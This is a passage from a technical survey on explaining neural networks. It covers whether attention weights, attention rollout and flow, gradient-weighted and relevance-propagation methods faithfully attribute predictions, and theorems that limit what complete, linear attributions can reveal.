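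Attention did about as well as gradients, or better, in networks that do not mix information between words before the attention layer. Recurrent networks, which mix information across the whole text, needed far more removals than networks that mix only neighbouring words. Both findings suggest that much of the problem arises before the attention layer, where information about one word spreads to the states of others.

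Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, predicted outcomes such as death within a year from doctors' notes. Adding attention to an LSTM raised the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by 0.08 to 0.13. Yet the attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients (τ between 0.24 and 0.49). When they replaced the learned weights with ones derived from a simple word-count model, without retraining, the AUC changed by at most 0.05, although the new weights often differed considerably from the old.

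An attention layer can be essential to a network's accuracy even if its weights are a poor guide to individual predictions. This weakens Naim and Asher's argument that attention weights must have explanatory value because transformers would perform much worse without attention.

Attention weights also have problems with plausibility. Mohankumar and colleagues found that LSTMs gave punctuation 28.6% of the total attention on Yelp reviews, 34.0% on Amazon reviews and 23.0% on pairs of questions, though punctuation made up only about 11% of the tokens. People preferred the weights of the LSTMs trained for varied hidden states to these in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset.

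### Tokens that draw weight without content

Transformers show a stronger form of the same pattern in attention sinks, which are tokens that receive large weights but contribute little. In many large language models the first token is a sink, whatever that token is, and some vision transformers put large weights on a few patches of plain background.

A simple reason is that the softmax makes the weights sum to one, so an attention head with nothing relevant to pass on still has to put its weight somewhere. If it puts the weight on a token with a small value vector, it adds almost nothing to the output. The first token in the example with weights $(0.9, 0.1)$ is such a token.

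Early evidence that some large attention weights have no effect on the output comes from BERT. In its middle layers, the marker that separates sentences receives the largest average weight, and earlier research had suggested that attention to this marker does nothing. Brunner and colleagues computed effective attention, which leaves out the part of the weights that has no effect on the layer's output. The peak on the marker disappeared, as did a similar peak on punctuation in the last layers, so most of the weight in these peaks had no effect.

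People who draw attention maps sometimes delete the sink and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, but this also discards information, because the map no longer shows how much weight the sink received. Suppose one head gives the sink 0.98 and two words 0.01 each, while another gives the sink 0.02 and the words 0.49 each. After rescaling, both maps show $(0.5, 0.5)$, although the second head passes on 49 times as much of the two words' values as the first.

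Attention weights can also fail to separate a language model's successes from its failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a certain word, which models sometimes break. When the model either produced or avoided the word, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The words "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. These comparisons cover the cases where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, which include most of the failures.

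The figures are averages over all attention heads and layers, so a difference in a few heads could be missed. The study also treats attention weights as a signal of where information flows, which does not directly show how the model uses that information. With nearly equal weights, the difference between obeying and disobeying could lie in the value vectors or the later layers, which an attention map does not show.

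## Attributions computed from attention

An attention map leaves out the value vectors, the other layers and the output score. Several methods add some of these back. The two-token example from the previous section is a convenient test for them. It has attention weights $(0.9, 0.1)$, contributions $(0, 5)$, a score of 0.5 and Shapley values $(-1, 1.5)$.

### Weighting by the value vectors

The output of an attention head is a sum of vectors, one per token. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measures the length of each of these vectors, $\|\alpha_t u_t\|$, where $u_t$ is the value vector of token $t$ after the layer's output matrix maps it back to the network's full vector size. In the two-token example the values are single numbers, so the length is 0 for the token with nine tenths of the attention and 0.5 for the other.

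This measure also avoids one failure of implementation invariance. Adding an attention head whose value vectors are all zero changes the average attention map but not this measure, because the head adds only zero vectors to the sum.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $u_t$ was −0.69 for the marker that separates sentences and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT tends to give the marker a short vector when its weight is large, so little of the marker reaches the output. Brunner and colleagues reached the same conclusion with effective attention. Common words also tended to have short vectors. A word's frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight.

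In a German-to-English translation model, vector lengths matched source words to their translations more accurately than attention weights did.

The length of a vector has no sign, so it does not distinguish contributions of 5 and −5. A long vector may also point in a direction that the head ignores, and two long vectors may cancel. Length does not depend on the head, so it cannot be linear in the head. Linearity requires replacing the length with $\alpha_t c_t$, the number the head computes from the vector. These numbers add up to the score only if a linear head without a bias directly follows the attention layer.

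### Rollout and flow

In a deep network, late layers mix vectors that are already mixtures of several input tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace this mixing back to the input with two methods, attention rollout and attention flow. Both average each layer's attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $W$ with one row per updated token. To account for the skip connection, they use $A = \tfrac12 W + \tfrac12 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Rollout multiplies the matrices $A$ across layers.

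Take two tokens and two layers with

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.6 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose that the score depends only on the first token's final vector. Its rollout values are the first row of $A_2 A_1$:

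$$0.6 \cdot 0.9 + 0.4 \cdot 0.3 = 0.66, \qquad 0.6 \cdot 0.1 + 0.4 \cdot 0.7 = 0.34$$

Each product is the weight of one path through the network. The last layer's raw weights, $(0.2, 0.8)$, are higher for the second token, but rollout gives the first token a higher score, because the first token's information also arrives through the second token's vector and the skip connections.

Rollout would be exactly right, up to a constant factor, if every layer only added the weighted average of the tokens' vectors to each vector. With these weights, the first token's final vector would be $2.64\,x_1 + 1.36\,x_2$, whose coefficients are 4 times rollout's $(0.66, 0.34)$. Real layers also transform the vectors. If the second layer's value matrix flips their sign, the final vector is $0.96\,x_1 - 0.96\,x_2$. The two tokens' coefficients are now equal in size and opposite in sign, but rollout still gives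 $(0.66, 0.34)$.

So rollout, unlike raw attention weights, refers to the input tokens, but it otherwise has the same faults. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information between features, not of exactly how the hidden states evolve. In practice, rollout has been used less carefully. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) notes that the paper that introduced the vision transformer already used it to map the output token's attention onto the image.

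Attention flow treats the entries of $A$ as capacities and computes the largest flow between a final vector and one input token. The flow along a path is limited by its smallest capacity. In the example, the first input token can receive 0.6 along one path and 0.3 along the other, a total of 0.9. The second can receive 0.1 and 0.4, a total of 0.5. These values add up to 1.4 because the method computes each flow separately, so the same capacity can count toward both tokens.

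Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown token and measured the effect on the probability of the correct answer. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, they measured correlations with input gradients instead, which were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14, respectively. The large gain over raw attention seems specific to the small model and its simple task.

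### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, claim that attention flows are Shapley values, and recommend flow to practitioners because Shapley values come with guarantees. Whether those guarantees are useful depends on the game for which the Shapley values are computed. In their game, the players are the tokens of one layer, and the payoff of a set of tokens is the total flow when only those tokens may carry it.

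The proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, point out that this is false, because the flows through tokens in one layer can depend on the same limited capacity elsewhere in the network. In the rollout example, the first input token alone allows a flow of 0.9 and the second alone 0.5, but both together allow only 1, since the capacities at the final vector add up to 1. The first token therefore adds 0.9 if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second. The Shapley values are $(0.7, 0.3)$, while the attention flows are $(0.9, 0.5)$.

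Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoid the competition by computing one maximum flow for the whole network and assigning each token its share of that flow. But a maximum flow may not be unique. In the example, $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$ both reach the total of 1, so the "Shapley value" depends on which solution the software returns.

Metzger and colleagues define another game, in which the payoff of a set is the sum of its members' separately computed flows. Attention flow is the Shapley value of this game, a result they call trivial. The payoff for both tokens together is 1.4, more than can actually pass. Defining a set's payoff as the sum of its members' numbers turns any list of numbers into Shapley values, including raw attention weights. This contradicts another claim by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, that no game has unequal attention weights as its Shapley values. Their proof relies on extra assumptions,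 such as that the remaining tokens take over the attention an absent token would have received.

None of these games involves the model's output. The total flow to a single final vector, such as that of a classification token, is 1 for every model and every input, so it cannot reflect the model's confidence, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that total flow does. Shapley values are linear in the payoff, but this makes them linear in the model only if the payoff is linear in the score. Here, doubling the score or reversing its sign leaves the attributions unchanged.

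They also suggest that if a token's flow is positive in one layer and zero in the next, the model has already extracted all the token's information about the label. The flow can't show this because it is computed without labels.

### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, bring in the class. They multiply gradients of the class's score by a relevance computed with a form of LRP, and combine the layers as rollout does. A simpler version followed in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), which uses the attention weights themselves in place of the relevance. For each layer it computes

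$$\bar A = \text{average over attention heads of } \left( \frac{\partial y}{\partial W} \odot W \right)^{+}$$

where $y$ is the score, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Starting from $R = I$, the method then updates $R$ to $R + \bar A R$ at every layer. The later version also handles networks in which image tokens draw on text tokens and the other way round.

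On the two-token example, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is $(0, 5)$, and multiplying by the weights gives $(0, 0.5)$. Value weighting with the head produces the same vector, but it requires extracting the value vectors. The method now depends on the score, but rectification removes evidence against a class, so contributions of $(0, -5)$ give a blank map.

The rectification comes before the average over attention heads, so opposing heads do not cancel. If one head contributes 0.5 through a token and another contributes −0.5, the token's net effect is zero but its value is 0.25.

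With more than one layer, the method is not even positively homogeneous. Suppose the classification token draws on token A in the second layer with a gradient-weighted value of 0.3 and on token M with a value of 0.4, and M drew on token B in the first layer with a value of 0.5. Then A gets 0.3 and B gets $0.4 \cdot 0.5 = 0.2$. Doubling the score only changes its units, but it doubles the gradients in both layers, so A gets 0.6 and B gets $0.8 \cdot 1 = 0.8$, which reverses their ranking. Standard Grad-CAM, even with its display steps, never reverses a ranking when the score is multiplied by a positive factor.

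### Holding the attention weights fixed

Treating the attention weights as constants, fixed at their values for the given input, restores linearity. The attention layer is then a linear map from value vectors to outputs, and one can pass relevance back through it as through any other linear layer.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, call this conservative propagation. If $p_{ij}$ is the fixed weight with which token $j$ draws on the vector $x_i$, the vector $x_i$ receives

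$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j)$$

with the calculation done separately for each entry of the vectors. They also fix the divisor in layer normalization. In practice nobody needs to program the rule. One marks the fixed quantities as constants in the code, so that no gradient flows through them, and computes gradient times input.

In the two-token example this gives $\alpha_t c_t = (0, 0.5)$. The attributions have signs and add up to the score. They are also linear in the head, because the fixed quantities depend on the input but not on the class. The network's feed-forward layers remain nonlinear. Conservative propagation uses the ordinary gradient there, while the common LRP rule described in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) passes relevance through an activation function unchanged. Neither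 choice depends on the class.

Ali and colleagues used the linearity to look for gender bias in a sentiment classifier. They explained the difference between its positive and negative outputs and ranked names by their attributions. Typically male Western names such as "lee" and "barry" pushed reviews most strongly towards the positive class.

In a test of completeness on two models, the sums of the attributions followed the output closely, with small gaps that probably come from biases. The sums for plain gradient times input did not follow it, and for handwritten digits they were almost anticorrelated with the output.

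The faithfulness test starts from a text of unknown tokens and puts the real ones back in order of relevance. The table shows the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, so higher is better. For the digits, which are represented as graphs of image patches, the test adds patches to an empty graph.

| Method | IMDb reviews | SST-2 comments | Emotion in tweets | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
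| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.324 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.542 | 0.862 |
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 | 0.358 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Same, attention weights fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
| Same, normalization fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
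| Same, both fixed | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

Most of the gain comes from fixing the normalization. Fixing the attention weights alone made the result slightly worse on IMDb, and fixing them in addition to the normalization added at most 0.015 on any of the nine datasets. The experiment is good evidence against rollout, which did little better than a random order on three of these four datasets, but only weak evidence for fixing attention weights.

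### What the fixed weights hide

When the attention weights are held fixed, the first token in the two-token example gets an attribution of 0 instead of its Shapley value of −1, because its effect on the second token's weight is ignored. In the gradient formula that Lopardo and colleagues derived, fixing the weights removes the term for the change in a token's attention score, leaving only the term for the token's value.

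The term dropped by holding attention weights fixed is often the interesting one. Suppose a language model reads "Anna lives in Rome. Ben lives in Oslo. Anna lives in" and continues with "Rome". An attention head that copies the city must attend to the right one, which depends on the second "Anna". Replacing that word with "Ben" should change the answer to "Oslo". Under fixed weights, however, this head's output is attributed entirely to "Rome" and not at all to the second "Anna", because that word's influence runs through the query.

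Holding the attention weights fixed gives an exact explanation of a function that equals the network at this input but ignores how the weights would change at other inputs. That function depends on how the network is implemented. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$, fixing $x_1$ as if it were an attention weight gives attributions $(0, 1)$, and fixing $x_2$ gives $(1, 0)$. Fixing the weights therefore makes the head linear but violates implementation invariance.

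*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how interpretable features inside a language model influence one another and the output on one prompt. The method makes the same trade-off by fixing the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for that prompt, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The graph can show, for example, that information moved from "Rome" to the last position, but not why the attention head attended to "Rome".

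A follow-up from the same company, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), attributes the attention pattern itself. If the query is a sum of feature vectors $q_i$ and the key a sum of feature vectors $k_j$, the attention score comes from the product

$$q \cdot k = \sum_i \sum_j q_i \cdot k_j$$

and each pair of features gets one term. In the example, a large term might pair "the person asked about is Anna" with "this is the city where Anna lives". The decomposition is exact for the attention score before the softmax. It assigns credit to pairs, though, so it does not reduce to one number per token without a further rule for splitting each pair.

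Fixing the attention weights is still current practice. *Playing the network backward* lists DAVE, a 2026 method, with conservative propagation among the methods that send relevance only through the value vectors.

### Relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that fixing the weights avoids the nonlinear part of attention without explaining it. Their method splits the relevance of each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two factors. It then passes the weights' half through the softmax. If $a_i$ is an attention score, $\alpha_i$ its weight and $R_i$ the relevance that this weight received, the attention score gets

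$$a_i \Big( R_i - \alpha_i \sum_j R_j \Big)$$

This approximates the softmax to first order at the actual attention scores. Finally, the method divides the relevance of each attention score equally between the query and the key.

We can run this on the two-token example, where the attention scores are 2.2 and 0:

1. The products $\alpha_t c_t$ are 0 and 0.5. The second value vector gets 0.25, and so does the second attention weight.
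2. The softmax rule gives the first attention score $2.2\,(0 - 0.9 \cdot 0.25) \approx -0.5$. The second gets zero because the rule multiplies by an attention score of 0.
3. The first token's key gets half of $-0.5$, and the token that supplied the query gets the other half.

The two tokens receive about $(-0.25, 0.25)$, and the query's token receives $-0.25$. The first token now has negative relevance, as it does in the Shapley values, and the query has some relevance too. But the three numbers add up to $-0.25$, while the score is 0.5.

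The missing 0.75 goes to a bias term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that some of a softmax's output belongs to no input, because it outputs equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. This is a fair point about the softmax, but the tokens account for less of the score than they do with fixed weights.

The rule is also sensitive to shifting all attention scores by the same constant, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Scores of 0 and −2.2 produce the same attention weights as 2.2 and 0, but with 0 and −2.2 the rule assigns the relevance of $-0.5$ to the second score and none to the first. How much this affects the relevance of the tokens depends on how the network produces the shift.

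For a fixed network, the attention rules are linear in the relevance passed down from the layer above, so they preserve linearity in the head. Achtibat and colleagues add the γ-rule for linear layers in vision transformers to reduce noise. This rule gives extra weight to positive connections, and a head that uses it loses linearity.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the equal split violates implementation invariance. Its example is $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the score is 24. A network that first multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ gives the attributions $(6, 6, 12)$, while one that first multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ gives $(12, 6, 6)$. Shapley values and integrated gradients from zero give 8 to each input. The same problem arises in attention without a softmax, which is also a chain of products, $QK^\top V$, that a network can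 compute in either order. The paper reports that the two orders gave different attributions in small models of this kind trained on handwritten digits.

They then compared AttnLRP with conservative propagation on BERT, using two sets of movie reviews. Conservative propagation agreed better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out, the change in the output when a single token is removed. Fixing the attention weights helped most in the middle and late layers, several of which had flatter attention patterns. In the early layers, AttnLRP's rules could do better. AttnLRP also did better on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of relevance.

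These results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. Leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for attributions that should add up to the score. In the product above, it gives 24 to each feature, a total of 72. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note the opposite failure: when two tokens carry the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. A method can therefore match leave-one-out well because it makes the same errors. On present evidence, fixed weights are the safer choice when the attributions have to add up to the score, and AttnLRP is worth its added complexity when the question is why the network attended where it did.

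### Transformers and additive models

All of these methods give one number per token or patch, which can lead readers to add them up. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a transformer cannot represent an additive model of text, in which each token adds a fixed amount to the score.

If a transformer has no information about positions, its output for a text that repeats a single token is the same for one copy as for a hundred. All copies start with the same vector, and attention averages identical vectors, so the copies remain identical in every layer. An additive model gives $b + nw$ for $n$ copies, where $b$ is a constant and $w$ is the amount each copy adds, so it can agree with the transformer for all $n$ only if $w$ is zero.

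This argument requires texts of varying length. If every text has exactly $n$ tokens, a single attention layer with equal weights and contributions of $n w_t$ computes the sum $\sum_t w_t$ exactly. Deleting words therefore causes the problem, but LIME avoids it because it replaces words, which keeps the length of its masked texts fixed.

The result also concerns exact representation, and a transformer can come close to an additive model on short texts. Suppose a special token with a contribution of zero has 1,000 times the attention weight of any word, and each word contributes $1000\,w_t$ before attention weighting. For texts of up to ten words, the score is then within 1% of $\sum_t w_t$, although nearly all of the attention has to go to the special token.

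The theorem is about the network, not the explanation method, so it does not contradict linearity in the model. Using the attributions to predict the effects of deletions fails, as it did for the product $x_1 x_2$.

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate model with two numbers per token, called SLALOM. Each token has a value $v_t$ and an importance $s_t$, and the surrogate predicts

$$\sum_t \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_u e^{s_u}}\, v_t$$

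The two-token example has this form, with values $(0, 5)$ and importances $(2.2, 0)$. The surrogate correctly predicts that the score rises to 5 without the first token and falls to 0 without the second. The fixed-weight attributions, $(0, 0.5)$, imply that deleting the first token does not change the score.

The method gains accuracy but loses linearity in the model. If two models have different importances for the same tokens, their sum generally cannot be described in this form. If the importances are the same and only the heads differ, the values add, which is the same limited linearity that fixed attention weights provide.

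### Learning a weight for each attention head

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, accept that raw attention weights are unreliable and ask whether a model can learn to read them. They want to know which parts of the preceding text led a language model to write a given passage. The direct method is to remove parts of the text, many times over, and measure how the probability of the passage changes. Their method, AT2, treats the weights of each attention head as a separate feature and estimates the influence of token $t$ as

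$$\hat\tau_t = \sum_h \theta_h\, \alpha_t^{(h)}$$

with one coefficient $\theta_h$ for each attention head $h$. They learn the coefficients from examples where they did remove text, so that the sum of the estimates for the removed tokens predicts the effect. Afterwards the method needs only the attention weights, which the model computes anyway.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs on par with methods that repeatedly remove text for each explanation, while using much less computation. They also used it to cut the less important parts of the documents a model uses to answer questions, and the answers improved.

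The coefficient replaces the contribution $c_t$ that value weighting computes exactly. Each attention head has only one coefficient, so it cannot correct the two-token example, where the first token would get nine times as much attribution as the second for any $\theta_h$. The good results suggest that in large models, with many attention heads to choose from, enough heads carry similar amounts from every token they attend to. Heads that mostly attend to sinks can get a coefficient near zero.

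AT2's scores are linear in the attention weights but not in the model. If AT2 uses the same coefficients for the candidate words "Rome" and "Oslo", it gives both words the same explanation, as raw attention weights do.

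## Whether linearity and completeness make an explanation reliable

People who read an attribution usually want to know how the model would behave if something changed. A rejected loan applicant may ask whether a higher income would raise the score, and a developer may ask whether a classifier depends on a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues (PNAS, 2024) prove that complete and linear attributions can fail to do better than guessing on such questions.

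### Reading an attribution as a test

"Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution" treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The reader has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an input $x$, and answers it from the attribution without seeing the model, using a rule that may be randomized.

The rule's sensitivity is the lowest probability that it answers yes, over all models for which yes is correct. Its specificity is the lowest probability that it answers no, over all models for which no is correct. Both terms come from medical testing, and this sensitivity is unrelated to the attribution property of the same name. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A reader who ignores the attribution and says yes with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1-p$.

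The theorem states that for complete and linear attributions, every rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If a rule correctly answers yes in at least 90% of the yes cases on every model, then on some model it correctly answers no in at most 10% of the no cases. Guessing yes 90% of the time, without using the attribution, does equally well.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies, at least partly, outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that the question concerns. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough that one can attach new linear pieces to a model outside the neighbourhood without changing its behaviour inside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this second condition, since each unit can add a kink.

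### Two models with one attribution

A one-variable example is enough to show the construction. The baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the question is whether raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 would raise the score. Both models below are linear between the listed points.

| | $x = 0$ | $x = 0.9$ | $x = 1$ | $x = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

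Model A is $\tfrac49 x + \tfrac59 \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$ and model B is $\tfrac23 x - \tfrac53 \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$. With one feature, a complete method must report $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 0.5 for both models. The correct answer is yes for A and no for B. If a reader who sees 0.5 says yes with probability $p$, the reader's rule is right on A with probability $p$ and on B with probability $1-p$. Its sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and its specificity at most $1-p$. A rule with sensitivity $s$ must have $p \geq s$, so its specificity is at most $1-s$.

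The score at the input is also 0.5 for both models, so knowing the prediction would not help. A larger attribution would not help either. A model whose score rises from 0 to 5.1 at $x = 0.9$ and then falls to 5 at $x = 1$ gets an attribution of 5, even though raising $x$ further lowers its score.

For several features, the proof can use models that are sums of one-variable functions. For such models, completeness and linearity in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues fix the attribution to feature $j$ at $f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j)$. Replacing A with B in one feature then leaves every feature's attribution unchanged.

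The usual kind of linearity would not be enough. Let $s$ be the slope of the score in $x_1$ at the input, and consider the rule that gives two features the attributions

$$\big(f(x) - f(x') + s,\; -s\big)$$

This rule is complete and linear in the model, yet one can read the slope in $x_1$ from its second entry. The theorem does not apply to it because it attributes the behaviour of feature 1 to feature 2. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed baseline do not do this, so the theorem covers them. Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model ignores, and the theorem does not cover them when features are correlated. When features are independent, conditional Shapley values equal the marginal values, so the bound applies.

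### The gradient and local questions

The input gradient at $x = 1$ is $+1$ for model A and $-1$ for model B, so it gives the correct answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, which is not complete, succeeds whenever the question is local enough. Completeness makes the difference here because it requires a method to report the change from the baseline. That report is accurate, but it does not tell the reader the slope.

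A gradient may describe a model's behavior only very close to the input. For example, a third model could have a score of 0.5 at $x = 1$, with slope $+1$ from 0.9 to 1.01 and slope $-2$ after that. Extrapolating from its gradient at $x = 1$ gives a score of 0.6 at $x = 1.1$, but the actual score there is 0.33.

Attributions can have the wrong sign even for functions without contrived kinks. Bilodeau and colleagues study a simple family of polynomials and find that the sign is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. (Their proof assumes, without stating it, that the baseline has mean 0.) For example, the function $f(x) = x^2 - ax$ changes by $1 - a$ between 0 and 1, so with a baseline of 0, completeness makes the attribution at 1 equal to $1 - a$. The slope at 1 is $2 - a$, which has the opposite sign whenever $a$ lies between 1 and 2. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign a quarter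 of the time if $a$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 4, and half of the time if the range is 0 to 2.

### What happened with trained networks

Neither the construction nor the polynomials came from training, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks. They trained 10 networks on each of several tabular and image datasets and explained each network's predictions on 20 examples. One task was recourse, which meant determining whether changing a feature would move the prediction in the desired direction. The other was to detect spurious features by determining whether the model's output depends on a given feature at all.

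On the image data, every method tested performed near chance. For people who use heat maps, this is the most worrying result in the paper, because the networks were not designed to defeat the explanations. But it can't be attributed to completeness and linearity alone, because no method did well enough to provide a contrast.

### Attention maps and rectified maps

The theorem does not cover attention maps or standard Grad-CAM, which are neither complete nor linear in the required sense, but this does not guarantee that they are reliable. The theorem also does not cover the learned ranking in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Arora and colleagues show that adding the same number to every score leaves their method's computations unchanged, so the sum of the scores cannot equal a change in the model's output. When there is only one component to rank, its score stays at its starting value of 0. One has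 to test whether such a ranking answers a given question.

For attention, a much simpler argument gives a bound of the same form. In the two-token example, the attention weights are $(0.9, 0.1)$ and the contributions are $(0, 5)$. Reversing the sign of the linear head and adding a bias of 1 changes the contributions to $(0, -5)$, but the output is still 0.5 and the attention map is the same.

The second token raises the score by 0.5 in the first network and lowers it by 0.5 in the second. A reader who uses the map to judge whether the token raises or lowers the score answers "raises" with some probability $p$ in both cases, and so is right with probability $p$ for the first network and $1-p$ for the second. Specificity is again at most one minus sensitivity.

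This argument needs fewer assumptions than the original theorem. It requires only that the class of heads contain the reversed head, as the class of linear final layers does. It doesn't require kinks or a baseline outside a neighbourhood. It also applies to rollout and effective attention, since neither uses the head, and to the spurious-feature question, because a head that ignores the attention layer's output gets the same map as one that relies on it.

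In practice, readers know slightly more than the bound assumes. People mostly explain the predicted class, and tokens that get attention may tend to support that class. This tendency would be a statistical regularity of trained networks and would have to be measured, since the map itself does not establish it.

Rectification creates a milder version of the problem. For example, two networks with global average pooling can each have two channels and two positions, with activations $(1, 0)$ in channel 1 and $(0, 1)$ in channel 2. If the channel weights are $(6, -4)$ in the first network and $(6, 0)$ in the second, unrectified Grad-CAM gives $(3, -2)$ and $(3, 0)$. Both maps become $(3, 0)$ after rectification, so a reader cannot tell whether position 2 lowers the score by 2, as in the first network, or has no effect, as in the second.

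The blank position does carry some information in this case, because it rules out that position 2 raises the score. Heads with separate weights for each position remove even that. Take the two-channel example from the Grad-CAM section, with activations $(2, 4)$ and $(3, 2)$, and compare its linear head with another:

| Weights for channel 1 | Weights for channel 2 | Position contributions | Grad-CAM before rectification | After |
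|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12, -1)$ | $(-\tfrac12, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | $(-\tfrac12, 1)$ | $(-\tfrac12, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |

The two heads have the same average weight per channel, so Grad-CAM gives them the same map, although each position has opposite effects in the two heads. The bound therefore holds for Grad-CAM, with or without rectification, for questions about sign at this layer. HiResCAM distinguishes the two heads, although it is linear and complete for them. This is consistent with the theorem, because the slope of a linear head cannot change, so linear heads do not meet the richness assumption.

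### How much the bound depends on the models

Sensitivity and specificity are worst cases over the whole class of models, so the bound could apply even to a rule that is right on 99% of the networks people actually train. The natural response to the theorem is therefore to consider a smaller class of models or an easier question.

Bilodeau and colleagues remark that limiting how steep a model can be is not enough. Models A and B already have no slope larger than 1, but their slopes change more abruptly than those of well-behaved models. If the second derivative of a one-variable model never exceeds $M$ in size, then its slope at 1 differs from $f(1) - f(0)$ by at most $M/2$. If $M$ is below 1, an attribution of 0.5 guarantees that the score is increasing at the input.

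Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a version for many features with values between 0 and 1. Any complete, sensitive and linear method gives each feature roughly the slope times the feature's change from the baseline, with an error of at most

$$\frac{L\,d}{2}\,M$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, $M$ bounds the second derivatives, and $L$ measures how much the attributions can change when the model's outputs change slightly. Integrated gradients have no finite $L$ when there are two or more features, as the rippling functions $f_n$ showed, but a direct argument gives a similar bound for them. The slope at a point on the path differs from the slope at the input by at most $M$ times the distance between the two points.

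These guarantees are weak for image networks because the bound grows with the number of features and a ReLU kink counts as infinite curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their result to ReLU networks by smoothing them, but $M$ grows as the smoothed network gets closer to the original.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly how much an explanation teaches us about the model. They start from a class of possible models and keep those that agree with the known prediction at $x$, and the explanation then rules out some more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining class has a strictly smaller Rademacher complexity than before, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels.

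The gradient is informative for linear functions, since the prediction and the slope determine the whole function. It stops being informative if the class also contains every differentiable function that stays within some small $\varepsilon$ of a linear one. One can change the slope of such a function at $x$ without changing its values at any other point in a finite sample, so learning the slope gives no information about those values. The gradient is also uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions. This is consistent with the positive result that Bilodeau and colleagues prove for the gradient, because their result concerns the function immediately around $x$, whereas Günther and colleagues ask what we learn about the function elsewhere.

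Restricting the class of functions can make explanations informative again. Gradients are informative for functions with bounded slopes and curvature, and Shapley values are informative for shallow decision trees, though not for decision trees in general. Günther and colleagues also suggest strengthening the explanation, for example by having the developer attest that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

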